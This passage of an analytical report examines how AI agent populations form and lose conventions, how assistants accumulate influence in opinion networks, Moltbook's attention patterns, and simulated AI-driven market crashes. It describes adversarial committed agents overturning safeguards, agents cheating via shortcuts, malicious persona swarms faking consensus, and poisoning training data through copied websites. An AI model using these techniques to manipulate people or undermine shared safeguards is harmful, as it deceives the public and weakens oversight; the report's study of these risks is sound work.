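Having only two words is another limitation. Passaro and colleagues point out that a larger choice opens indirect routes from one convention to another and changes how many committed agents an attack needs, citing *Indirect tipping* (2026), by Flint, Aiello and others. As an invented example, moving a population straight from A to C might take 40 percent committed agents, while moving it from A to B and then from B to C might take only 10 percent at each step. An attacker could then use the same 10 percent to promote B and, once B is established, to promote C. A test that compared only A and C would overstate the number of agents needed fourfold. Critical masses do differ greatly from one pair of words to another, so indirect routes that need fewer agents are plausible.

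Agents' memory may also affect how easily a convention is overturned. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) reports a ten-letter naming game played by 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on eight small networks, where each agent had three neighbours and a memory of 2, 5 or 10 meetings. The rule that best described their choices was to play what partners had recently played most, much like the rule Centola and colleagues assumed for people. This suggests that a longer memory should make a convention harder to overturn among AI agents too. Passaro and colleagues' results can't confirm this, because they kept memory at five meetings.

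A longer memory also made it harder to form a single convention. Agents that remembered 10 meetings ended up with more rival letters than agents that remembered 2. On networks with separate clusters and long paths between them, agents with the 10-meeting memory settled after about 190 meetings, but different clusters often settled on different letters. On better-mixed networks, they took about 615 meetings and ended up less divided. With a memory of 2 meetings, the better-mixed networks settled faster than the clustered ones. Agents that linked different parts of a network had the most trouble matching their partners because they received conflicting signals.

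Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not include committed agents in their study, but their results raise a problem for using critical mass as a measure of resilience. If a population has several local conventions, there is no single convention to overturn. A small committed group might change the convention in one cluster but not in the others. Whether this counts as resilience depends on whether losing one cluster is enough to cause harm or all of them would have to be lost.

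The agents in all these studies were also unusually easy to fool. Their memories recorded which word a partner used but not who the partner was, so they couldn't notice that the same few partners never switched words. Every agent in a population ran on the same model, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. A more capable agent with a longer memory might identify the committed agents and discount them, although it would still lose points whenever it met one and refused to use the same word.

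### Conventions with something at stake

In the naming game, nobody is better off with Q than with M. Many real conventions are different. If purchasing agents always check an invoice against an order before paying, the check has value even when others skip it. We can add this to the simple memory model from the human experiment, using the scores that AI agents received. Suppose the old convention is worth b extra points at every meeting, whether or not the partner matches. An agent that expects a share q of its partners to use the new convention gains from switching only if

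q > 1/2 + b/300

If the old convention is worth 50 extra points (b = 50), an agent switches only when it expects more than two thirds of its partners to use the new one, instead of more than half. With a memory of 12 meetings, this raises the critical mass from about 24 percent to about 43 percent. But if the new convention is worth 50 extra points (b = −50), for instance because skipping the check saves time, the critical mass falls to about 10 percent. At b = −150, agents switch without any committed agents. The cheating in DeepMind's research swarm was closer to this last case, because the shortcut benefited an agent whether or not others used it.

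So the results on word choice could overstate the risk to safeguards that agents have good reason to keep, and understate it for safeguards that agents lose something by keeping. People also grow attached to how they do things, as Centola and colleagues acknowledge. When they built a bias towards the old convention into their model, the critical mass rose only slightly, but the calculation above shows that a large enough bias matters a great deal. Punishment could matter as well. Shymanski and colleagues note that a social norm differs from a mere convention in that others enforce it, but their model leaves enforcement out. The naming games with AI agents leave it out too, since both agents lose the same amount when they fail to match and nobody can punish the one that broke with custom.

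*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studies choices that agents aren't neutral about, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. It describes each agent as having a pull towards the majority and a bias of its own towards one of the opinions. If the pull is strong enough, a group can remain stuck on an opinion that its members would reject individually, and a few adversarial agents can push it there permanently. In tests of three models with groups of 20 to 500, the pull stayed the same or grew slightly as groups got larger, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. Larger groups are therefore probably at least as easy to push into this state. The agents' own bias gives them some protection, but apparently not complete protection.

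These agents were still only stating opinions, with no money or anyone's welfare at stake. Outside the laboratory, agents already develop conventions that nobody asked for. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes simulated worlds where agents began to call independent reviewers "cold hands" and used "the ledger remembers" to mean that past actions would count against you. Such phrases are harmless in themselves, but the second is close to a rule of conduct. In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Baronchelli expects agents acting for different people to negotiate prices, make bookings and shortlist applications, mostly without a person seeing the exchange. If a committed minority changed the custom in such a market, people might notice only the worse prices or the missing applicants.

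## Where does influence collect when AI agents join a network?

In the naming game, an agent has to pick one word or another. Many opinions can move by degrees, such as an estimate of next year's inflation or of a medicine's risks. A single member can then pull a whole group part of the way towards its own view, and how far depends on who listens to whom.

### Repeated averaging

In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, every member of a group starts with an opinion, expressed as a number. In each round, members replace their number with a weighted average of their own and those of the members they listen to. The weights never change. If opinions can travel from every member to every other, even indirectly, the group normally ends up agreeing on one number.

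That number is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and a member's influence weight is the weight its own starting opinion gets in that average. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain how to calculate it. Each member who gives this member any weight, including the member itself, contributes their own influence weight multiplied by the weight they give, and the sum of these contributions is the member's influence weight. A member therefore gains influence by having influential listeners. Google's PageRank system for ranking web pages uses a related measure.

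Suppose everyone in a town gives an AI assistant a weight of w = 0.2 and divides the other 0.8 among themselves and their neighbours. The assistant gives the townspeople a combined weight of v = 0.05 and keeps 0.95 on its own previous answer. If S is the assistant's influence weight, the townspeople's weights add up to 1 − S, and the rule gives

S = 0.95S + 0.2(1 − S)

So 0.05S = 0.2(1 − S), and S = 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. In general,

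S = w / (w + v)

The assistant's influence doesn't depend on the size of the town. With a thousand people, its starting opinion still makes up 80 percent of the final one, and the average person's makes up 0.02 percent. If the assistant starts at 100 and everyone else at 0, the assistant is at 95 and the others are at 20 after one round. After ten rounds they are at about 81 and 75, and they eventually meet at 80. Each person gives the assistant only a fifth of their attention, but their neighbours also pass on its opinion.

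Only the ratio of w to v affects where the town ends up. If both weights were a tenth as large, the assistant's share would still be 80 percent, but the gap between the assistant and the people would take about 27 rounds to halve instead of two or three.

A member can dominate a network even if almost no one listens to it directly. Golub and Jackson describe a long chain in which each member listens mostly to the one before it. If each puts 90 percent weight on the views of the member before it and 10 percent on those of the member after it, the first member has about 89 percent of the influence, although only one other member listens to it directly. Similarly, an AI assistant could have a lot of influence even if only a few journalists consult it.

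### When a crowd is wise

If everyone starts with the truth plus an independent error, a large group could average the errors away. Golub and Jackson proved that the final opinion approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero. When attention is mutual and people divide it equally among their contacts, a member's influence weight is its degree (its number of connections) divided by the sum of all degrees. The final opinion then fails to approach the truth only if some member keeps a substantial fraction of all the connections however large the network becomes.

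One widely used assistant breaks the condition because its share of influence stays at 80 percent however large the town is. The variance of the final error therefore can't fall below 64 percent (0.8²) of the variance of the assistant's own error. Correlated errors create a similar floor, but this one comes from how people distribute their attention.

A good assistant may still be worth having. Suppose its typical error is a tenth of a person's, and everyone in the town would have equal influence without it. By the same arithmetic, the assistant helps towns of fewer than 150 people and harms larger ones. Influence is rarely equal in real towns, so the assistant could well be an improvement in much larger ones.

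Using several assistants helps only partly. If four share the town's attention equally and make independent errors, the floor drops from 64 to 16 percent of one assistant's error variance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.48, the figure implied by Ross and colleagues' trading estimates, the floor drops only to 39 percent. The condition also still fails, because with the number of assistants fixed at four, no assistant's influence vanishes as the town grows.

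### Members that never update

If v = 0, the assistant is never influenced by others, and its share rises to 100 percent because everyone else keeps moving towards its position. A language model in use is fairly close to this in the short run. A user's objection may change its answer in one conversation, but the next user generally gets the original answer until the company retrains the model or gives it new information.

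In this model, a single member who never updates eventually brings everyone else to its opinion, whereas committed agents need a critical mass to overturn a convention. But if the others give that member a weight of only 0.001, closing half the gap between their opinions and its own would take nearly 700 rounds, so its influence may be purely theoretical.

Two members that never change their opinions can keep a group's opinion between theirs. Suppose people each give a weight of 0.2 to a source fixed at 100, 0.1 to a source fixed at 0, and the remaining 0.7 to the rest of the group. Their opinions settle at 0.2/0.3 of the way from 0 to 100, or about 67, wherever they started. If different people listen to different fixed sources, they never agree. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that models with stubborn members often predict lasting disagreement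 or polarisation for this reason.

The model's main weakness is its rigidity. Golub and Jackson acknowledge that its members never adjust whom they trust and don't notice when they hear the same information twice. Real people, though, may stop consulting an assistant that has misled them. The formula shows how modest reliance can add up to a dominant influence, but predicting a real group's opinion would require measuring w and v and checking that they don't change.

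### An assistant that learns from its users

Companies retrain models on text that people write after consulting earlier models. Acemoglu and colleagues add this loop to DeGroot's model. The AI assistant in their version starts with no information of its own. Its first answer is a weighted average of people's opinions, and it then updates that answer at a fixed speed. It can't introduce a new error, but it can change how much weight each person's opinion gets.

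The researchers divide people into a majority and a minority who talk mostly among themselves. Say the majority is two thirds of the population, and a connection within a group is five times as likely as one between groups. Ideally, the majority would have 67 percent of the influence. Without an assistant it has 76 percent, because people in the larger group mostly hear one another and the smaller group hears them too. Suppose the assistant's training data represent both groups fairly. The paper's equations then give these shares for the majority:

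| Weight people give the assistant | Assistant replaces 95% of its answer each round | Assistant replaces 5% each round |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in both groups | 72% | 68% |
| 1% in the majority, 90% in the minority | 81% | 71% |

The slow assistant brings the majority's share closer to 67 percent in both cases. The fast assistant moves the share further from 67 percent when the minority relies heavily on the assistant. Minority members who listen to the assistant instead of one another stop repeating what they originally knew, while the majority keeps talking.

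Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that, above a certain speed of updating, practically no way of weighting the training data improves learning across the whole range of segregation and reliance they consider. Below that speed, some ways do.

The effect of slow updating depends on where the assistant's first answer came from, which explains the apparent contradiction with the town example, where an assistant that hardly updated had too much influence. A slow assistant preserves its first answer, which is harmful if that answer was one company's mistake but useful if it was a fair sample of what people thought before they influenced one another. Real models contain some company mistakes and some of people's independent opinions.

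The paper also compares one global assistant with a separate assistant for each subject. Each separate assistant is trained on the people who know its subject, and those people trust it most. The separate assistants improved learning on every subject, and replacing them with a global one worsened learning on at least one subject.

### Who gets attention on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, lets researchers see which agents pay attention to which others in a large population of AI agents. Researchers usually draw a connection from the commenting account to the account that wrote the post.

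Attention on Moltbook was extremely unequal from the start. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers 15,083 accounts active in the first twelve days. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same amount and close to 1 when one account has nearly everything, was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) reports that the top tenth of accounts received nearly half of all incoming interactions, and that highly connected accounts interacted mainly with poorly connected ones.

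Attention also went mostly one way. In the largest collection, which covers 40 days, *Form Without Function* reports that only 3.3 percent of these connections were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. In DeGroot's model, one-way attention gives a few members large influence weights.

Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, looked for a core among 39,924 accounts by repeatedly removing the least connected ones. This left 343 accounts, or 0.9 percent, each connected to at least 102 others in the core. The division into a dense core and a sparse periphery fits the data only loosely, with a score of 0.11 where 1 would be perfect.

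They then repeated the classic test of removing members at random or by rank. The table shows the size of the largest connected group as a percentage of its original size:

| Accounts removed | At random | Most commented on | Most active in commenting on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 98 | 75 |
| 5% | 94 | 73 | 59 |
| 10% | 86 | 64 | 45 |
| 20% | 78 | 49 | 15 |

Random removals did little damage beyond the loss of the removed accounts. Removing the accounts that commented on the most others broke the network up quickly, as in the models with large hubs. Removing the accounts that received the most comments did less damage. After the top 20 percent of these were removed, about half the network was still connected, whereas the hub network in Albert and colleagues' simulation had fallen apart at 18 percent.

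The test shows that the map of comments is fragile, but it doesn't show that useful information would have stopped flowing, because there may not have been much to begin with. An account that comments on thousands of posts is paying attention to others, but it doesn't necessarily receive attention in return. One account wrote over 120,000 of the 1.5 million comments in this collection. Removing it deletes thousands of lines from the map, but the other agents may lose nothing they used. According to *Form Without Function*, 97 percent of comments received no upvotes, and in 86 percent of discussions no comment got a reply.

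Upvotes are also doubtful evidence of influence. The account with the highest reputation score, about 235,000 points, had written four posts. *Form Without Function* concludes that the top accounts didn't earn their scores by participating on the platform.

### Were the accounts independent?

A few people could have been behind much of the activity on Moltbook. The security company Wiz found an unsecured database showing that about 17,000 human accounts operated the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports this finding and adds that four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments in the first two weeks. Their share fell to 0.5 percent after the platform intervened.

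Li also tried to separate agents acting on their own from agents that people were prompting. Most of the agents run on software that activates them at regular intervals, so irregular posting could indicate that a person was prompting them. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Li classified accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3 percent of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8 percent were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. None of the six most famous episodes, which included a new religion and manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

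Posting patterns after a 44-hour outage lend the method some support. Every agent had to log in again, and 88 percent of the authors who posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 37 percent overall.

But during the study, on 5 February, the platform told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours, according to *Form Without Function*. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for one week and every half hour for the next would have a ratio of 1.24, so Li would count it as human-influenced even if no human had influenced it. The 54.8 percent figure is therefore probably too high.

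*Form Without Function* disputes that anyone ran large groups of agents. It found 106,916 owners' accounts on the social network X, nearly all of which controlled a single agent. Wiz's count may have included many registered agents that never posted. But 71 percent of the owners' accounts had neither a picture nor a description, and the typical account had no followers, so one person could have opened many of them. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and that humans pretending to be agents may have written some of the content.

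Even a truly separate agent takes direction from someone. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a programmable persona. Hou and Ji therefore treat Moltbook as a mixed system of humans and AI. The inequality of attention is well established because several teams found it in different samples, but we can't tell from them whether agents would produce the same hubs without human direction.

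### A few companies behind many agents

Counting accounts also hides how many of them depend on the same company. The usual measure of concentration adds up the squares of the companies' market shares, so it is 1 for a monopoly and 0.25 for four equal companies. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives these figures:

| Market | Largest shares | Sum of squared shares | Original source |
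|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots, worldwide, September 2026 | One provider has 80.5% of usage | 0.66 | StatCounter, a web analytics company |
| Business spending on models, 2025 | Three providers have 88% together | About 0.28 | Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic |

Consumer use is thus about as concentrated as a market with one and a half equal companies, while business use is closer to a market with three and a half. The business figure is weaker evidence because it is older and comes from a firm with a stake in one of the companies it ranks.

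The 80.5 percent is a share of chatbot use, and it is close to the 80 percent in the town example only by coincidence. A person may often ask a chatbot for recipes without ever letting it influence their politics. To estimate influence from market share, we would also need to know how much weight people give the answers.

Kohli makes such a calculation for AI investment advice. However many clients use agents, the agents' views together carry about as much information as those of 2.0 independent investors if providers are as concentrated as in the consumer market, and 2.7 if they are as concentrated as in the business market. Even with infinitely many small providers, the number would rise only to 3.5, because models from different companies tend to produce similar views. These results assume that 40 percent of the variation in agents' views comes from each client's own circumstances, and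 the numbers would be higher if agents tailored their advice more.

### Can AI swarms change what people believe?

Someone could gain influence without owning a popular assistant. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that one operator could run thousands of AI personas that remember their histories, vary their wording, learn from reactions and work across platforms with little supervision.

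The central argument is that a swarm could create false agreement. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. A swarm could introduce the same claim into many communities, phrase it to suit each of them, and like its own posts. Readers would take this for independent agreement and pass the claim on. In DeGroot's terms, the thousand personas are a single member who speaks through a thousand accounts and never updates its opinion.

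Other harms in the paper could happen even if no one believed the swarm. Mass harassment could drive politicians or journalists out of public life. If people come to suspect that most posts are artificial, they may retreat to celebrities and verified accounts, which would concentrate influence in even fewer hubs. The swarm might operate from the edge of a network, where Schroeder and colleagues say mobilisation often begins. Committed agents in Passaro and colleagues' simulations were much more effective at hubs, but a newcomer can join at the edge immediately, whereas becoming a hub may take years.

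The paper also describes a way to reach people through their assistants. A group of pro-Kremlin websites known as the Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of domains that few humans visit, which suggests that its operators are targeting the programs that collect training data. If an assistant determines most of a town's final opinion, someone can shift that opinion much more easily by changing the assistant than by persuading the residents.

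Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and evidence from earlier campaigns gives sceptics considerable support. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter, but 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The accepted manuscript of Schroeder and colleagues' paper adds that field experiments on online manipulation find modest changes in attitude, if any.

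Language models have done better in the laboratory, where they have changed deep-seated beliefs, but participants in an experiment have agreed to read or talk to the end. A swarm first has to get people's attention and then compete with fixed influences, such as a trusted newspaper or loyalty to a party. Suppose people give those fixed influences a total weight of 0.10. A swarm with a weight of 0.02 would move the final opinion a sixth of the way towards its own position. If hardly anyone saw its messages, the swarm might have a weight of only 0.002 and would then move opinion just 2 percent of the way, however persuasive the messages were.

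Schroeder and colleagues reply that human labour limited the 2016 campaign and that AI removes this limit. They are probably right that AI makes messages cheaper to produce and test. It is much less clear that cheaper messages win more attention, because every other campaign can produce them too and readers have no more time to read them. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but this does not show that they changed votes. The case for large effects on public opinion therefore still rests on laboratory results and on reasoning about what swarms could do.

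### Influence that needs no persuasion

Weak evidence of persuasion is less reassuring for purchases and investments, because an agent that buys for someone doesn't have to change that person's mind. A customer may still believe one shop is best while the agent orders from another. Influence here is better measured by the share of money or decisions that passes through the agent, which a poll of opinions would miss.

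This share can be much smaller than the share of people who consult AI. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62 percent used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22 percent used them to help decide what to hold. Where agents do place the trades, an attacker who compromises one provider does about 5.7 times as much damage at today's concentration as in a diversified market, according to Kohli's model.

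Those who control the infrastructure have even more influence, because they set the terms on which everyone else acts. Every half hour, Moltbook's agents fetch a file of instructions from the platform and follow it step by step. When the platform limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell by 88 percent. After it redesigned the file around 1 March, the number of posts fell by 48 percent. Requests in the platform's documents, such as to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until the platform made them steps in the file.

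These comparisons are before-and-after, and the platform sometimes changed several things at once. In late February it introduced a puzzle to verify agents and loosened the rules on following others. Posts rose by 160 percent, but nobody can say how much each change contributed.

Defaults can affect where agents post, even if nobody intends them to. In 41 saved copies of the instruction files, every code example sent posts to "general", one of the platform's 5,400 communities. That community received 63 percent of all posts. Automated cryptocurrency messages account for much of this, but without them its share would still have been about 23 percent.

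Anyone who breaks into the infrastructure gains the same power. Moltbook's exposed database let outsiders post as any agent, so an attacker could have posted from the most popular accounts without building a following. A map of who comments on whom would show neither this weakness nor the power of the instruction file.

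## What could AI agents do to financial markets under stress?

Agents that trade for people can move a market without changing anyone's opinion, and they do the most harm when many of them sell at once. Automated traders took part in the crashes of October 1987 and May 2010. They were far simpler than today's agents, but investigators could reconstruct who sold what and when. Nobody has yet done that for a crash involving AI agents.

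### October 1987: selling because prices had fallen

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6 percent. Many large investors were using "portfolio insurance", a strategy meant to limit their losses. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) explains that computer models worked out how much of a portfolio to keep in shares at each price level. That amount shrank as prices fell, so investors using the strategy sold into falling markets. They mostly sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were cheaper to trade than the shares.

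Prices had started falling the week before, after bad trade figures and a proposed tax change. By Friday the S&P 500 index was down more than 9 percent for the week, and the insurers had not finished the sales their models required. Other institutions guessed that more of these sales were coming and sold first. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash, found that three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares on the Monday and that three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Insurers made about 40 percent of that day's futures sales, excluding those by market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day.

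Arbitrageurs spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York by buying the cheaper futures and selling the more expensive shares. The futures exchange also demanded cash from everyone whose position had lost value, and only later paid those whose positions had gained. The demands were about ten times their usual size and left traders with less money to buy with. Meanwhile, reports of completed trades arrived more than an hour late, so investors didn't know what they had sold.

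Before trading opened on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply the financial system with cash, and its officials phoned the big New York banks to keep them lending to brokers. Shares rose, then fell again. They recovered around midday while futures trading was suspended, dropped when it resumed, and rose more steadily in the afternoon as companies announced plans to buy back their own shares. So much happened that day that it is hard to say which measure mattered most. On Monday, a remark by the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible trading halt had led traders to sell for fear of being locked in.

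Economists still disagree about how much portfolio insurers contributed to the 1987 crash. The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) calls the "cascade theory" perhaps the most widely held view. In this theory, portfolio insurance and arbitrage turned a moderate fall into a crash. But Carlson quotes the acting head of the futures regulator, who said that the trades didn't follow the pattern the theory requires. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange concluded that portfolio insurance contributed significantly but couldn't explain the size of the crash by itself. That seems the safest conclusion, since other investors made 60 percent of the futures sales.

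### May 2010: selling because others were trading

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 began when, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, a popular type of S&P 500 future, worth about $4.1 billion in total. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. So if trading doubled, the program would sell twice as fast, even if the extra trading was just intermediaries passing the same contracts back and forth.

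Fast automated traders bought some of the contracts at first, but they had little room for more. Kirilenko and colleagues studied every account in this market and identified 16 high-frequency traders, which normally did about a third of all trading. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Shortly before the low point, they rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. They traded much as they usually did, so the crash didn't require any of them to malfunction. By 2:45, the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

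An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders, and trading restarted with an auction. Prices stabilised and began to recover, although the program had sold fewer than half of its contracts. But the pause covered only this futures market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

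In 1987 lower prices led to more selling, while in 2010 the seller's program responded to volume. Kohli gives a simple formula for a loop that works through prices. Let κ be the further fall, in percent, that automatic selling causes after each fall of 1 percent. If κ is below 1, then

total fall = first fall / (1 − κ)

With κ = 0.5, an initial fall of 4 percent grows to 8 percent, and with κ = 0.8 it grows to 20 percent. At κ = 1 or more, the fall never stops by itself. In the formula, κ is proportional to the share of the market that follows the rule, so a rule harmless for one investor may be dangerous when much of the market uses it.

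### A simulated market of AI wealth advisers

The figures on provider concentration came from an October 2026 study in which Kohli also asked whether AI agents managing people's savings could produce a crash of this kind. Kohli used an agent-based model with thousands of clients, 20 large US companies and daily trading. The underlying price changes come from real returns between 1990 and 2022, which Kohli cut into blocks and reshuffled. The agents are sets of rules, not language models.

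Each agent has a view on which shares will do well. It revises the client's portfolio when it talks with the client, which happens more often after large market moves, and checks the portfolio's risk every day. Half the agents have a volatility target. For a client who normally keeps 60 percent in shares, the target is 12 percent a year, so if the portfolio's estimated volatility rises to 24 percent, the agent halves the client's holding of shares. Three in ten agents have a loss limit and halve the holding once the portfolio is more than 15 percent below its peak. Agents make all these trades at once.

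Their trades move prices in proportion to the square root of the unabsorbed orders, so four times as much unabsorbed selling has only twice the effect. Researchers have found this relationship in real markets. Kohli based most of the other figures, including the companies' market shares and how often households trade, on published data. Kohli assumed the share of the market that agents manage and varied it from 1 to 15 percent.

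The main measure, tail liquidation, is how far the agents' own trading pushes down the share index over five days, at a level exceeded only in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. Kohli reports that it rose from 62 basis points (0.62 percent) when agents managed 1 percent of the market to 141 at 5 percent and 216 at 15 percent. At that highest level of adoption, agents pushed the index down by at least 2.16 percent in the worst 1 percent of periods, in addition to any effect of the news.

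Ordinary volatility barely changed, from 19.5 percent a year without agents to 19.7 percent with agents managing 15 percent of the market, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would have missed the problem. Speed mattered more, and agents did worse than a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed its clients once a month, on different days. When agents managed 5 percent of the market, their tail liquidation was about 1.8 times as high as the adviser's, with a large margin of error of plus or minus 0.79.

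### Two independent advisers

Because so many agents use the same few models, one might expect the selling to come from their shared opinions. Kohli measures how much they share with the effective number of independent decision-makers. It depends on three quantities:

- h is the part of an agent's view that comes from its own client's circumstances, assumed to be 0.4.
- ρ is the correlation between the views of models from different companies, before adding the client's part. Kohli takes 0.48 from Ross and colleagues' estimate of the risk floor.
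- H is the sum of the squared market shares, which is also the chance that two randomly chosen agents use the same company. For consumer chatbots it is 0.66.

Two agents that use the same company have views with a correlation of 1 − h. If they use different companies, the correlation is (1 − h)ρ. Averaged over all pairs, it is (1 − h)[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]. As with the risk floor, the effective number for a very large group is 1 divided by this average correlation:

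effective number = 1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

With Kohli's figures, the term in brackets is 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66 = 0.823. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.494, so the effective number is 1/0.494, or 2.0. If there were infinitely many tiny providers, H would be 0 and the effective number would rise to only 1/(0.6 × 0.48), or 3.5. More personal advice would increase it further, since raising h to 0.8 with today's providers gives 6.1.

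Yet the effective number predicted market-wide selling poorly. Tail liquidation was nearly the same in simulations with a single provider as in those with fully independent views. Raising h to 0.8 even made tail liquidation about 6 percent worse.

An agent that likes one company's shares sells another's to buy them, so its views mostly move money around within the market. When Kohli made agents trade more strongly on their views, individual share prices became more distorted but the index did not. The index fell when the agents all wanted fewer shares of any kind, and their risk rules were the main cause of this. A rise in volatility reached every agent through the same risk model on the same day. The agents were mostly reacting to the same news rather than to one another's sales, so this is common exposure more than contagion. Even in a harsher version of the simulation, κ reached only about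 0.06.

But the result depends on what the agents' views are about. Kohli also gave agents false bad news for five days, which made them pessimistic about returns in general. When every provider's agents received it, the index fell by about 122 basis points, and splitting the market equally among ten providers did not reduce the fall. When only one provider's agents received it, the index fell by 105 basis points if that provider had 80 percent of the market, and by 19 if it had 10 percent. Agents' shared views can therefore cause a market-wide fall if they agree that people should sell shares. Using several providers protects against a fault at one of them, but not against false news that reaches them all.

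### Changing the rules instead of the models

Kohli then tested ways to reduce tail liquidation, with agents managing 5 percent of the market. Each test used the same clients and price histories with and without the change:

| Change | Effect on tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | 0% (± 5) |
| More personal advice (h = 0.8) | +6% (± 3) |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% (± 4) |
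| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (± 6) |
| Limiting agents' total trading on days of heavy selling | −35% (± 4) |
| Giving agents different risk settings | −52% (± 6) |
| Different settings, slower trades and the limit together | −63% (± 4) |

Different risk settings work because agents no longer reach their selling points on the same day, and every client still has a risk limit. Combining these settings with the trading limit also meant that the trading limit applied on only 0.7 percent of days, compared with 14.6 percent when it was used alone. Clients seemed to lose nothing on average, but the estimates varied too widely to rule out a modest loss.

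The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent had a volatility target, giving agents different settings cut tail liquidation by 65 percent, while slowing their trading cut it by 19 percent. When every agent had a loss limit, slower trading cut it by 34 percent and different settings had no clear effect. A simplified version of Kohli's theory had suggested the opposite, which is a reason to test such remedies in a full model before regulators require them.

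In replays of past crises, AI agents did the most harm in fast crashes. The market fell 39.7 percent in the 2020 crash, and agents with 10 percent of the market would have deepened that fall by another 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 with the combined changes. In the slow decline of 2008, agents sold early and started buying again before the bottom, which made the lowest point about 1.5 percentage points less deep.

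Kohli also built a warning index from the total of all agents' trades, public prices and an estimate of how far trades move prices. The index from the first half of a simulation explained 56 percent of the variation in tail liquidation in the second half, while provider concentration explained none. Platforms could supply the totals without revealing any client's trades. Kohli tested the index only in markets that the same model generated, so its performance in a real market is unknown.

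### How much weight the simulation can bear

Kohli is an independent researcher working alone, and no data yet exist on how AI advisers trade in a crisis. The results depend most on the assumed risk rules. If few real agents use volatility targets or loss limits, the main cause of selling disappears, and if all of them do, tail liquidation rises to 283 basis points at 5 percent adoption. The estimated levels of liquidation are also imprecise, since what appears to be the same starting case gives 141 basis points in one set of runs and 195 in another. The comparisons in the table are more reliable because they hold the price histories fixed, and the combined changes cut tail liquidation by 59 to 70 percent under 14 alternative assumptions.

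The simulation leaves out some features of the earlier crashes. It runs in one-day steps, whereas the Flash Crash reached its low in 13 minutes. It has no traders who guess that agents are about to sell and sell before them, as institutions did in 1987. Its buyers are also much less prone to withdraw than buyers were in 2010. When Kohli made them withdraw more sharply as volatility rose, one of three simulated markets collapsed completely, though all three survived with the combined changes. The case for varying the agents' rules therefore looks stronger than the estimate of how bad a crisis would be if the rules were not varied.

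### When selling more slowly is not enough

Nagaraj and Lee want authorities to limit dependence on any one AI model in advance. Their theory focuses on harm that nobody can undo. In a hypothetical case, thousands of agents send payments to a thief who moves the money abroad, and any control that acts after the payments is too late, however good it is.

This conclusion follows partly from how Nagaraj and Lee define irreversible actions. They assume that a review can't intercept these actions, so only prevention can work. But many market losses can be reversed after they begin. In 2010, prices recovered within about half an hour, and a five-second pause was enough to start the recovery. An investor who sold at the bottom, or a firm that failed before prices recovered, would still have a permanent loss.

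Nagaraj and Lee also consider deliberate attacks. A model that runs thousands of agents is an attractive target, because one successful attack works against many of them. Better detection may push attackers towards actions that do damage before anyone can respond. Firms will tend to spend too little on prevention, since much of the benefit goes to other firms, and this gives regulators a reason to step in.

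The simulation and this argument mostly concern different dangers, although Kohli presents the simulation as qualifying the argument because more providers didn't reduce market-wide selling. Kohli's test with false news at one provider supports Nagaraj and Lee, since a smaller provider did less damage. Their remedy would do little about a volatility rule that agents on every model follow, and spreading out the rules would not recover stolen money.

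### Runs that finish before anyone can respond

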